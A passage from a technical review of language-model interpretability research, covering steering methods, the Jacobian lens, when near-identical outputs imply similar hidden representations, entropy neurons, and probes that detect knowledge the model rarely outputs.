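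A more serious gap is between the theory and the measure of side effects. The proof that the rule protects unrelated tokens applies to this measure only if the verb forms have a small share of the probability. Wang and colleagues state that this holds in their tests, but they accepted only prompts on which the top three verb forms had at least 70% of the probability. The lower divergences are still an experimental result, but the theorem does not explain them.

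Picozzi's preprint provides some independent evidence for the general rule. Using other models and objectives, Picozzi predicted how much less a step based on G would disturb the output than a plain step with the same effect. At three increasing step sizes, the measured advantage averaged 92%, 86% and 76% of the predicted one. The prediction became less accurate as the steps grew, as in the three-word example, but it remains useful beyond very small steps.

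When Picozzi recomputed the direction after every step, the sum of the divergences along the path was 11 to 127 times smaller than with plain steps. This advantage is much larger than FishBack's, but the two aren't directly comparable because Picozzi added up the changes in the whole output from one step to the next, while Wang and colleagues compared only the unrelated tokens at the start and the end. Picozzi also didn't repeat the verb experiments, so the agreement supports the formula more than it supports FishBack's particular figures.

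Both methods normally need a new calculation for every prompt, because G depends on the text. Picozzi also computed a single steering vector from four prompts, using G averaged over four reference prompts. On eight new prompts per objective, this vector moved the average behaviour in the intended direction in all 24 settings. It changed the continuations of the reference prompts a third to a sixth as much as plain steering did.

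### Curved paths through the days of the week

One can also measure output change by steering through hidden states like those the model normally produces, instead of computing derivatives. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the hidden states at layer 28, near the end of the network, across all questions with the same answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The curve was a loop with the seven days in order. The output distributions formed a similar loop, because the model gives the right answer's neighboring days most of the probability it doesn't give to the right answer.

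To steer from one day to another, the researchers replaced the hidden state with points along the loop. Probability moved from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday. When the points followed a straight line instead, probability jumped between non-neighbouring days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day near the midpoint. "Friend" gained probability at the midpoint between "father" and "mother" for a similar reason.

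They repeated the experiment with months, letters and ages. The first two columns of numbers in the next table show how closely distances between hidden states correlate with distances along the output curve. The last two show how far steering took the outputs from that curve, added up over the whole path.

| Task | Correlation, curved distance | Correlation, straight distance | Deviation, curved steering | Deviation, straight steering |
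|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The researchers also worked backwards, searching for hidden states that would move the output along its normal curve. The paths they found resembled the curve of normal hidden states more closely than a straight line did, with R² values of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42. Ages had the weakest match.

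Similar results held for a grid of words that the model learned from its prompt, and for a small video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill. The video result is weaker evidence of a link between hidden states and outputs, because its "output" distribution over positions is a softmax of distances between hidden states. The correlation of 0.99 between the two curves therefore follows partly from how the output was defined. The predicted video frames are better evidence, since the car moved smoothly when the hidden states followed the curved path and became blurred when they followed the straight one.

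The deviation score favours outputs that resemble the model's usual answer to a single question. An even mixture of Monday and Thursday would score badly, although it might be the right prediction for a text that leaves the day open. A curved path is therefore a third way to move between two states, and it produces neither the normalised product nor the mixture. It suits concepts with a natural order, but it is less clear which outputs should lie between a refusal and a harmful answer.

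Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested refusal or sycophancy, looked only at the next token, and needed to know the order of the days or letters to fit their curves. Wang and colleagues criticise the method for fitting its geometry to data without guaranteeing that the resulting direction is the best one. However, FishBack's own guarantee covers only small steps, and its rule does not require the hidden state to stay near those the model normally produces.

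### Content that a model can put into words

G describes how a hidden state affects the next token of one particular text. A model may also hold content that it could express later or in another context. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens to look for such content.

For each layer, the matrix J̄ is the average derivative of the last layer's state, at the same position and all later positions, with respect to the middle-layer state x. The average is over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying a hidden state by J̄ and applying the logit lens to the result gives a ranked list of tokens. Each row of UJ̄ is a direction in the middle layer for one token. Moving the state along that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later.

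In one test, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" as the top token at several middle layers, although the model was about to write "edly", the rest of the word. The top token switched to "edly" in the last few layers.

Only a few of these token directions are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate each hidden state by a sum of at most about 25 of them, with positive weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance of the hidden states. To test whether it matters more than this share suggests, they prompted the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item for another in the hidden states at every token position.

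| What they exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| Directions from the Jacobian lens | 88% |
| The part of each concept's vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The remaining part of the vector | 5% |

The part of a concept's vector inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the researchers scaled the two parts to equal length before the exchange. When they also stopped later layers from writing the new concept back into the J-space, the effect of the part outside it fell to zero. Most of what distinguishes one concept from another in the hidden states therefore contributed almost nothing to the model's answer about what it was thinking of.

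Information outside the J-space can also affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues report that a model still writes fluently with its J-space suppressed. They also gave the model a passage set in the past, asking once for the next word and once when the events took place. "Past" appeared in the lens only when they asked about the time, but when they asked for the next word, the model still gave one in the right tense. The tense therefore affected the output without a word for it appearing in the J-space.

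The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face website, aims to reproduce a small example on an open model. The lens's readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the network, and the basic version finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

Averaging the derivatives can also hide strong effects. The persona vectors of Bigelow and colleagues made "Yes" more likely on some statements and "No" more likely on others. These effects would largely cancel in an average over both kinds of statement, so the lens could miss a direction that changed every answer. Averaging G instead, as Picozzi did, avoids the cancellation because the predicted divergence is never negative. But an average of G shows only how much a direction changes the output, not which words it makes more likely.

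## Models with almost the same outputs and differently arranged clusters

If two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities for every text, a linear map usually turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. When such a map exists, good and bad states that are linearly separable in one model are also linearly separable in the other. If the outputs are only almost the same, the states may be linearly separable in one model but not in the other.

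### Exactly equal outputs

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) start from the exact case, which earlier work had already settled. Let h and h′ be the final hidden states of two models for the same text, both with d entries, and let u_i and u′_i be their unembeddings. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds, so for every token i and a fixed reference token 0,

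(u_i − u_0) · h = (u′_i − u′_0) · h′.

Choose d tokens besides the reference token. Let D be the matrix with rows u_i − u_0, and D′ the corresponding matrix for the other model. Then Dh = D′h′, and if D has an inverse,

h = Mh′, with M = D⁻¹D′.

M doesn't depend on the text, so a single linear map relates all the hidden states.

The result requires a diversity condition on both tokens and texts. First, there must be d + 1 tokens for which the d differences u_i − u_0 are linearly independent. In two dimensions, for example, this holds unless all the unembeddings lie on one line. This part makes D invertible, and it is also the condition under which the output probabilities determine the score of every probe on the final hidden state. The second part requires the same of the hidden states of d + 1 texts, which makes M invertible. Nielsen and colleagues consider the condition easy to meet in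 a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

Since h = Mh′, a probe w on the first model gives the score w · h = (Mᵀw) · h′, so the probe Mᵀw gives every text the same score in the second model. Distances between hidden states can still differ. For example, dividing the first entry of every hidden state by 100 and multiplying the first entry of every unembedding by 100 leaves all the logits unchanged, but two clusters that were 10 units apart along that entry are now 0.1 apart. A model's exact outputs therefore determine whether two groups of hidden states are linearly separable, but not how wide the margin is or whether the groups look like distinct clusters.

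### Swapping two clusters

Two models can have almost the same outputs even though their clusters are arranged differently. In a small example, both models have two-dimensional hidden states and the same four words, "father", "mother", "friend" and "teacher". The unembeddings have length ρ and point in the four compass directions. Each word has a cluster of hidden states that predict it, centred on the unit vector in the direction of its unembedding. The second model swaps the unembeddings of "mother" and "friend", along with their clusters.

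| | East | North | West | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | father | mother | friend | teacher |
| Second model | father | friend | mother | teacher |

For ρ = 6, the centre of the "father" cluster gives these outputs:

| | Father | Mother | Friend | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, first model | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Logits, second model | 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities, first model | 0.995 | 0.0025 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 |
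| Probabilities, second model | 0.995 | 0.000006 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

The KL divergence between the two outputs is only 0.015, and the other three cluster centres give the same value. Doubling ρ to 12 reduces it to 0.00007.

In the first model, a line from north-west to south-east separates "father" and "mother" from "friend" and "teacher". No line can do this in the second model, because the two pairs have the same midpoint. A linear probe for parents would therefore work perfectly on the first model and fail on the second, although the two models make almost identical predictions.

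The first model's probe can be written as a weighted sum of log-probabilities, with equal positive weights on "father" and "mother" and equal negative weights on the other two words. In the second model, the same sum is zero for every hidden state. The sum differs so much between the models because it depends on the logarithms of the tiny probabilities, which the two models assign to different words.

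Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result for any model with more tokens than dimensions. All unembeddings have length ρ, and each hidden state is closer in direction to one of them than to any other. The second model permutes the unembeddings and moves each hidden state so that it keeps its length and its angle to the unembedding of the token it predicts. As ρ grows, both models give that token a probability approaching 1, so the KL divergence between them goes to zero. The hidden states don't change with ρ. Nielsen and colleagues then show that no linear map connects the two arrangements. They take two sequences of hidden states that approach the same point from opposite sides of the border between two clusters. In the second model, the corresponding sequences approach different points, which can't happen under a linear map because linear maps are continuous.

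They also calculated the values for one family of such pairs. Canonical correlation finds the directions in two sets of hidden states along which the sets correlate most strongly. The mean correlation over these directions is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the sets, and near 0 if they have almost no linear relation.

| Length of unembeddings ρ | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
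|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

A corollary extends the result to training. If every input has exactly one right label, both models in such a pair can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss, so a low loss does not determine how the clusters are arranged. The next word in a text is rarely certain, so the corollary does not apply directly to language. But Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, which leaves many tokens with tiny probabilities.

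The effect of a swap also depends on the number of dimensions. If there are no more clusters than dimensions and the clusters' centres are linearly independent, a linear map can rearrange the centres in any order, so swapping two of them doesn't harm a probe that depends only on the centres. The swap matters in the example because there are four clusters in two dimensions. A language model has far more tokens than dimensions, but the problem may never appear in a study that compares only a few clusters.

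### Trucks between cars and ships

Similar permutations occur in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and restricted the final hidden states to two dimensions, where each class formed a cluster. "Truck" and "automobile" were neighbours every time, but the other neighbour of "truck" was "ship" in one training run and "horse" in another. The two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

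This experiment is weaker evidence than the construction because the two classifiers' outputs were not close. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, higher than in any row of the table above. The experiment shows that equally good models can arrange their clusters differently, but not that models with almost equal outputs do so. Two dimensions also leave unusually little room for ten classes.

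### Counting the unlikely tokens

The KL divergence multiplies each difference in log-probability by the token's probability. In the four-word example, the log-odds of "mother" against "friend" in the "father" cluster are ρ in the first model and −ρ in the second. The gap of 2ρ widens as ρ grows, but the probabilities of both words shrink exponentially, so the gap contributes less and less to the divergence. To guarantee similar hidden states, a measure must give more weight to differences in the log-probabilities of unlikely tokens.

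The distance that Nielsen and colleagues propose does this by comparing log-probabilities without multiplying them by probabilities. For each token i, let s_i be the standard deviation, across texts, of its log-odds against the reference token. The main part of the distance compares

log p_i / s_i with log p′_i / s′_i

and takes the standard deviation of their difference across texts. It does the same for the reference token's log-probability, with the same two divisors. The calculation then swaps the roles of texts and tokens, and the distance is the largest value found. Two further terms compare the standard deviations themselves, with a very small weight, so that the distance is zero only if the outputs are equal.

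This works because log-odds are linear in the final hidden state. If d suitable log-odds agree between two models, apart from a constant factor and offset for each, a linear map with an offset relates their hidden states. When the log-odds agree only approximately, at a distance of ε, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2dε by the theorem, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the pairs in the table, the distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence fell almost to zero, and the dissimilarity never dropped below 0.999.

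The guarantee is too weak for a large model because it is meaningful only if ε is below 1/(2d), which is 0.25 in two dimensions but about 0.0001 in 4,096. In small experiments, though, the distance was still informative well above that limit. Nielsen and colleagues trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, to classify points in a plane by their angle. They used twenty random starts per width and kept the networks with over 90% accuracy. The distances between outputs were smaller and varied less between runs for wider networks, whose hidden states were also more similar. Larger models may therefore agree more than the worst case suggests, but these networks were tiny and had only two-dimensional hidden states.

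### The logit distance

The follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler distance. Subtract the mean from each model's logits and take the ordinary distance between the two lists:

d_logit² = the average over texts of |z − z′|².

This is the distance in Aitchison's geometry, in which the softmax is linear. In the four-word example, it doubles from 8.5 at ρ = 6 to 17 at ρ = 12, while the KL divergence falls by a factor of 200.

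The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so close logits guarantee close probabilities. The converse holds only if both models give every token at least some probability τ, with τ below 1/3. In that case,

d_logit² ≤ 4 (log τ)² / τ × KL.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can't exceed one in 100,000. Even at that value, a KL divergence of 0.001 would allow a logit distance of about 230. Real models give many tokens much smaller probabilities, which makes the bound even looser. The 2026 paper also shows that the dependence on τ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

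Another theorem in the paper concerns probes directly. Suppose a probe on the first model gives the exact probabilities of a concept. The best probe on the second model then has a KL divergence from those probabilities of at most

½ a² d_logit²,

where a measures how large the weights must be when one writes the first probe as a weighted sum of unembeddings, as in reproducing a probe from log-probabilities. A probe that needs large weights may therefore carry over poorly even between models with similar logits.

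### Students that copy the answers but not the clusters

Distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual method minimises the KL divergence between their output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues compared it with minimising the squared logit distance on three classification tasks: points in a plane with seven labels, photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100), and artificial pictures of birds in 33 classes. All figures are averages over five teachers with five students each.

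| Task | Teacher's accuracy | Student trained on | Student's accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 99.9% | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Points | 99.9% | Logit distance | 99.9% | 1.00 |
| Photographs | 54% | KL divergence | 48% | 0.52 |
| Photographs | 54% | Logit distance | 49% | 0.76 |
| Birds | 91% | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 |
| Birds | 91% | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 |

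The bird pictures also had labels for 33 attribute values, such as the colour of the crest, and the researchers had trained the teachers to make these linearly readable from the hidden states. Linear classifiers identified the attribute in 92% of cases from the teachers' hidden states, in 72% from those of students trained on the squared logit distance, and in only 6% from those of students trained on the KL divergence. Guessing gives 3%. The students trained on the KL divergence were slightly better than their teachers at naming the bird, so testing only their answers would not reveal that the attribute clusters were gone.

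However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of near-equal outputs. On the points and the birds, the students trained on logits also reached a lower KL divergence from their teachers than the students trained to minimise it. Some of the failure may therefore come from training that did not reach a close match. Matching logits may also lead a student to copy meaningless differences among unlikely labels.

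The researchers have not yet tested the method on language models. They also mention studies in which normally trained networks did learn linearly similar representations. The theorems about the KL divergence don't predict this, so something else, perhaps the early phase of training, may push networks towards similar arrangements.

### Ten language models compared

Picozzi compared ten independently trained language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and two other kinds of network. For each model, he measured the Fisher–Rao distance between the next-token distributions for every pair of texts in a common set. This distance is the length of the shortest path between two distributions, as measured by the output metric. He then checked whether two models ranked the pairs in the same order, from most to least similar.

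The mean rank correlation was 0.88 for distances between outputs, compared with 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. Outputs agreed better than hidden states in all 29 pairs of models that came from different families and used different tokenizers. Differences in tokenization did not explain the result. When Picozzi reduced each prediction to the first byte of the text that follows, the correlation between models with different tokenizers was 0.91.

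This agreement seems to come from the language. Picozzi trained three kinds of network on pairs of invented languages with the same token frequencies but different rules. Changing the language altered the distances between outputs almost exactly as expected from the rules, while changing the kind of network made little difference.

The gap between 0.88 and 0.62 could arise because the clusters are in a different order, or because they are linearly equivalent and related by a map that changes only the distances between hidden states. Picozzi confirmed that random linear maps of this kind steadily lowered the agreement between hidden states and left the agreement between outputs unchanged. Canonical correlation would be a better test because linear maps don't affect it.

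Even with a correlation of 0.88, the models' predictions differ noticeably. Among models with the same tokenizer, the typical distance between two models' predictions for the same text was 0.30 to 0.71, measured between the square roots of the probabilities, where the maximum is 1.41. The models are much more similar in which texts they predict similar continuations for than in the continuations they predict.

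Picozzi also proves that two models' rankings must converge as their prediction errors shrink. This is consistent with the permuted clusters because his theorem is about distances between outputs. Those distances hardly depend on tokens that are unlikely after both texts, but hidden states can differ in the log-odds of exactly those tokens.

His results do give some reason to expect broad categories to carry over between models. A linear classifier for eight semantic categories, trained on one model, was right 66% of the time on other models, compared with 72% on its own model and 12.5% for guessing.

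### Inferring clusters from outputs

Two models may behave almost identically even if only one has separate good and bad clusters, so the absence of these clusters does not show that a model behaves differently from one that has them. This weakens the link that Wolf and colleagues draw between clusters and mixtures, because whether an output is a weighted average of a good and a bad distribution depends only on the probabilities. In the four-word example, the two models' probabilities are nearly the same, so their outputs are nearly equally close to any given mixture, but only one model has linearly separable groups.

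Rare bad behaviour makes the problem worse, because its small probabilities have little effect on the KL divergence. If one model begins its reply with an insult once in ten million replies and an otherwise identical model does so once in 1,000, the KL divergence from the first to the second is only 0.001.

The theorems also cover only the final hidden state. Nielsen and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that extending them to earlier layers would first require an exact result for those layers, and none exists yet. Most of the clusters reported for refusal or deceit come from the middle layers, where equal outputs guarantee even less about how clusters are arranged.

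To infer final-layer clusters reliably, one needs the log-odds of very unlikely tokens, which samples of the model's text can't provide. Someone who has the model's weights can calculate these log-odds exactly, but can also read the hidden states directly.

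## Differences in the hidden state that the next-token probabilities do not show

Two groups of hidden states in the same model can lie far apart yet give almost the same next-token probabilities. This happens when the difference between them affects only very unlikely tokens, or lies in a direction that has little effect on the output layer's logits. The difference may also affect only the prediction of a later token.

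### Shifts in very unlikely tokens

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million, and its logit rises by 5 while all other logits stay the same. The token's odds grow by a factor of exp(5), about 148, so its probability rises to about 0.00015. Sampling at this point would still produce the token only about once in 6,700 draws. Its logit would have to rise by 13.8 in total for the token to become as likely as all other tokens together.

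However rare the token is, a probe along the difference between its unembedding and that of "the" still registers the full 5 units.

The output changes much more when the shift covers many tokens. If 1,000 insults each have a probability of one in a million, raising all their logits by 5 increases their total probability from 0.1% to 13%. The effect of a gap between good and bad states therefore depends on the total probability of the affected tokens, which cannot be inferred from the width of the gap.

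### Directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores

Some changes in the hidden state h barely affect any logit. The singular value decomposition of U can be used to find them. It gives a set of perpendicular directions in hidden space, each with a singular value. Moving h by one unit along one of these directions changes the logits by a vector whose length is that direction's singular value, so if the value is close to zero, even a large move has little effect.

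In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found about a dozen such directions in GPT-2 small. Its hidden states have 768 entries, and the singular values drop almost to zero around the 755th. This surprised them because a model that has to score 50,257 tokens with 768 numbers might be expected to use all of them. They also found that training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, produces more of these directions.

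In the three-word model with father, mother and friend, we can add a third entry to the hidden state and give all three words a zero in that position. The third entry then has no direct effect on the logits. But the last normalisation, which here rescales the vector to length 4, includes it in the length. In the table, we start from the state after "He is my" and increase the third entry.

| State before normalisation | State after normalisation | Probabilities (father, mother, friend) | Equivalent temperature |
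|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) | (0.72, 0.01, 0.27) | 1 |
| (4, 0, 4) | (2.83, 0, 2.83) | (0.64, 0.04, 0.32) | 1.41 |
| (4, 0, 12) | (1.26, 0, 3.79) | (0.50, 0.14, 0.36) | 3.16 |

A larger third entry shrinks all the logits by the same factor, just as a higher temperature does. The words keep the same ranking, but their probabilities become more even. In a real model the match with temperature is only approximate, because the normalisation adds a learned offset after rescaling, and this offset does not shrink.

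A probe could easily separate states with a third entry of 4 from states with a third entry of 12, although "father" is the most likely word in both groups. If the groups were good and bad states, this difference could not reverse a preference for the good answer over the bad one. But it could make bad answers more frequent, because a flatter distribution gives unlikely words more probability. In the table, the probability of "mother" rises from 0.01 to 0.14.

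### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo and colleagues showed that trained models use this mechanism. In their study, a neuron is one entry in the intermediate layer of a feedforward component. When active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in GPT-2's last layer whose vectors are unusually long but have little direct effect on the logits. They called these entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens.

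Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which tends to shrink long vectors that serve no purpose. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suspected that these neurons had an indirect effect, and traced it in GPT-2 small. The neurons write almost entirely into directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores. This makes the residual stream longer, so the last normalisation divides it by a larger standard deviation. The part of the stream that determines the logits shrinks, the logits move closer together, and the entropy rises.

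To test this, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average over many texts and measured the change in the model's loss. They then repeated this with the standard deviation fixed at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect. The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and Phi-2, but only about 40% in Pythia and Gemma, so other mechanisms must also contribute in those two.

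The neurons seem to help the model hedge. One of the strongest in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is right, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is particularly active in repeated text. The researchers repeated 100 tokens from a web page, which made the model very confident the second time. When they held the neuron at its average level from the first pass, the entropy fell by up to 70%. Switching off three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activity close to its level before the repetition.

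Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by changing the logits directly. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text, which moves the output probabilities towards or away from those frequencies. Unlike the entropy neurons, they would show up in an analysis of logits.

### Later work on these neurons

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025) tested the role of the normalisation by removing it. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number in one part of GPT-2 at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement. This increased the loss on filtered test data by only 0.03 to 0.10. In GPT-2 medium, they identified the same three entropy neurons before and after the change. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages increased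 the loss in the original model but had no effect in the altered one.

The altered model was also more overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper gives the first gap as 0.0019, but its confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests a misprint.) The increase in overconfidence was so large that Baroni and colleagues think the entropy neurons explain only part of it.

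Their models can also be used to check direct logit attribution, which holds the standard deviation fixed and so misses most of what an entropy neuron does. The method's error for attention heads averaged 49% of the size of the true effects in the original GPT-2 small and was zero in the version without normalisation.

*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini et al., 2025) tests whether entropy neurons also restrain copying from the prompt. It uses prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". In the small model Phi-1.5, the researchers replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages. Where the model had first given neither the learned answer nor the one in the prompt, it switched to the prompt's answer in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. Where it had first given the learned answer,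 it switched in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

The effect is small. Rescaling the logits cannot explain it, because the researchers always took the most likely token, and shrinking all logits by the same factor never changes which token that is. The switches must come from the neurons' remaining direct effect on the logits or from the offset in the normalisation.

Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons of Llama 3 8B have shorter vectors than its other neurons, so the weight-decay argument that first drew attention to entropy neurons doesn't apply to every model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, in base models and the chat models made from them, so these neurons don't explain why the two differ in confidence.

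### What a probe finds and what the model answers

A probe sometimes identifies the right answer to a question when the model almost never gives it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured this gap by asking chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B roughly 1,700 factual questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were right.

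They define a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the output or from the hidden states. The researchers tried three output scores:

- the probability of generating the answer;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
- the probability of the word "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct.

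The internal score came from a linear probe on a hidden state computed from the question and the answer together. It ranked answers better than every output score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its advantage over the best output score averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives Gemma's scores for four of the six candidate answers.

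| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | almost 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers first. But it scores "Volvo Buses" below one half, so it would have classified every answer as incorrect if each had been scored and classified separately.

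For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in those samples. An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has a probability below about 0.3%, so the hidden states can differ clearly between right and wrong answers even when the right answer's output probability is very small.

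Ranking the sampled answers better helps only if the right answer is among them. Always taking the most likely next token gave an average accuracy of 21.2%, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to samples that lacked it, accuracy rose to 32.0%.

Part of the gap arises because the probe judges an answer already in the text, whereas the first two output scores measure how readily the model produces it. The "True" score also judges a given answer. It was the best of the three output scores in every setting, and it is the reason Llama's gap is small. Some of the information missing from the usual output therefore appears when the model is asked to judge an answer.

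Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an internal score that beats every score based on token probabilities, but they could test only a few of these. If the unembedding matrix loses no direction, a linear probe on the final hidden state can't meet this definition, because its score is a weighted sum of next-token log-probabilities. The researchers trained their probe on whichever layer worked best on a separate set of questions. Their result is best understood as a gap between a probe and the usual ways of reading the output.

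### What the probe may have learned by itself

A probe trained on labelled answers may learn the task itself instead of detecting information the model uses. For example, it could learn that certain names are often record labels, and then rank answers well even if the model does not use this pattern.

As precautions, Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the training questions separate from those in the test questions and compared answers only within the same question. A probe that merely detected difficult questions would give all the answers to a question similar scores, which would not help it rank them. They trained the probe mostly on questions that the model answered correctly, pairing its right answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature, so that the hidden states were likely to contain the distinction the probe had to learn.

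The probe ranked answers much better than the probability of generating them did, which suggests that it was not just detecting unlikely text. It could have learned to do that because the wrong answers were sampled at high temperature, which produces more unlikely text. The probe may still have learned general rules about which kinds of name suit which questions. Separating the training facts from the test facts does not rule this out, because such rules would also apply to new facts.

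Researchers can also test whether the direction a probe finds affects the model's answers. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an answer is correct and uses them to steer the residual stream. This improved accuracy and calibration (how closely confidence matches accuracy) in all three models tested, which makes it less likely that such probes find only patterns the model can't use. However, steering also adds information from the labelled training answers, so the improvement does not prove that the model already had that information.

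### Effects on later tokens

A difference in the hidden states may have no effect on the next token but a large effect on a later one. Suppose a story has introduced Sam as either a man or a woman, and continues "Sam is my". After "Sam", the next word is "is" in either case. After "my", the model has to predict "father" or "mother", and its attention heads can use what the middle layers stored at "Sam". Separate clusters for men and women at "Sam" would therefore help the model predict the later word, even though the next-token probabilities at "Sam" are the same.

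The KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is a sum with one term for each position:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_t the average over texts from P of KL(P(x_t | earlier tokens) ‖ Q(x_t | earlier tokens)).

A measurement at the next token gives only the first term, and the others can be large when it is zero.

Only states below the top of the network can have this delayed effect. In each layer, attention uses the outputs of earlier layers at previous positions, but no layer takes the final hidden state h as input, so h influences later text only through the sampled token. If two final hidden states give the same probabilities, the difference between them has no effect on later text, even if a probe separates them perfectly. The hidden states for the same two texts may also differ in the middle layers, and that difference can affect later text.

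*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) describes an example in LLaMA 2. The paper calls the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values "dark" because they barely affect the unembedding matrix's output. In the 13-billion-parameter model, an early feedforward component adds a very long, almost entirely dark vector to the state of the first token, which marks the beginning of the text. An attention head's weights over the available positions must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to read must still attend to something. Such heads attend to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

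Removing the dark part of the residual stream soon after this layer made the model's predictions much worse. Removing it only from the first token had a similar effect. Cancedda then exchanged the dark parts of the states between different texts. The first token's state is the same in every text, so the exchange left it unchanged, and the sharp drop in performance disappeared. Removing a quarter of the directions after layer 12 while keeping the dark ones increased the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. A direction that looks irrelevant to the output layer can therefore be essential to the rest of the network.

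Zhao and colleagues found clusters of hidden states at the end of an instruction. The next token there is fixed, so the clusters can affect only the later reply. To detect such an effect, one has to change the hidden state at that position and compare the replies.

### Different prompts, different states

In principle, the final hidden state contains all the information in the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2026) proves that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same state at the last token. A map with this property is called injective.

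In the proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the states of two prompts as a function of the model's weights. The components of a standard transformer are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them near every point, so the squared distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve has no area. The researchers construct one set of weights for which the two states differ, so the function is not zero everywhere. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore give different states with probability one. They also show that gradient descent cannot map a region with volume into a set with none, so this remains true after training.

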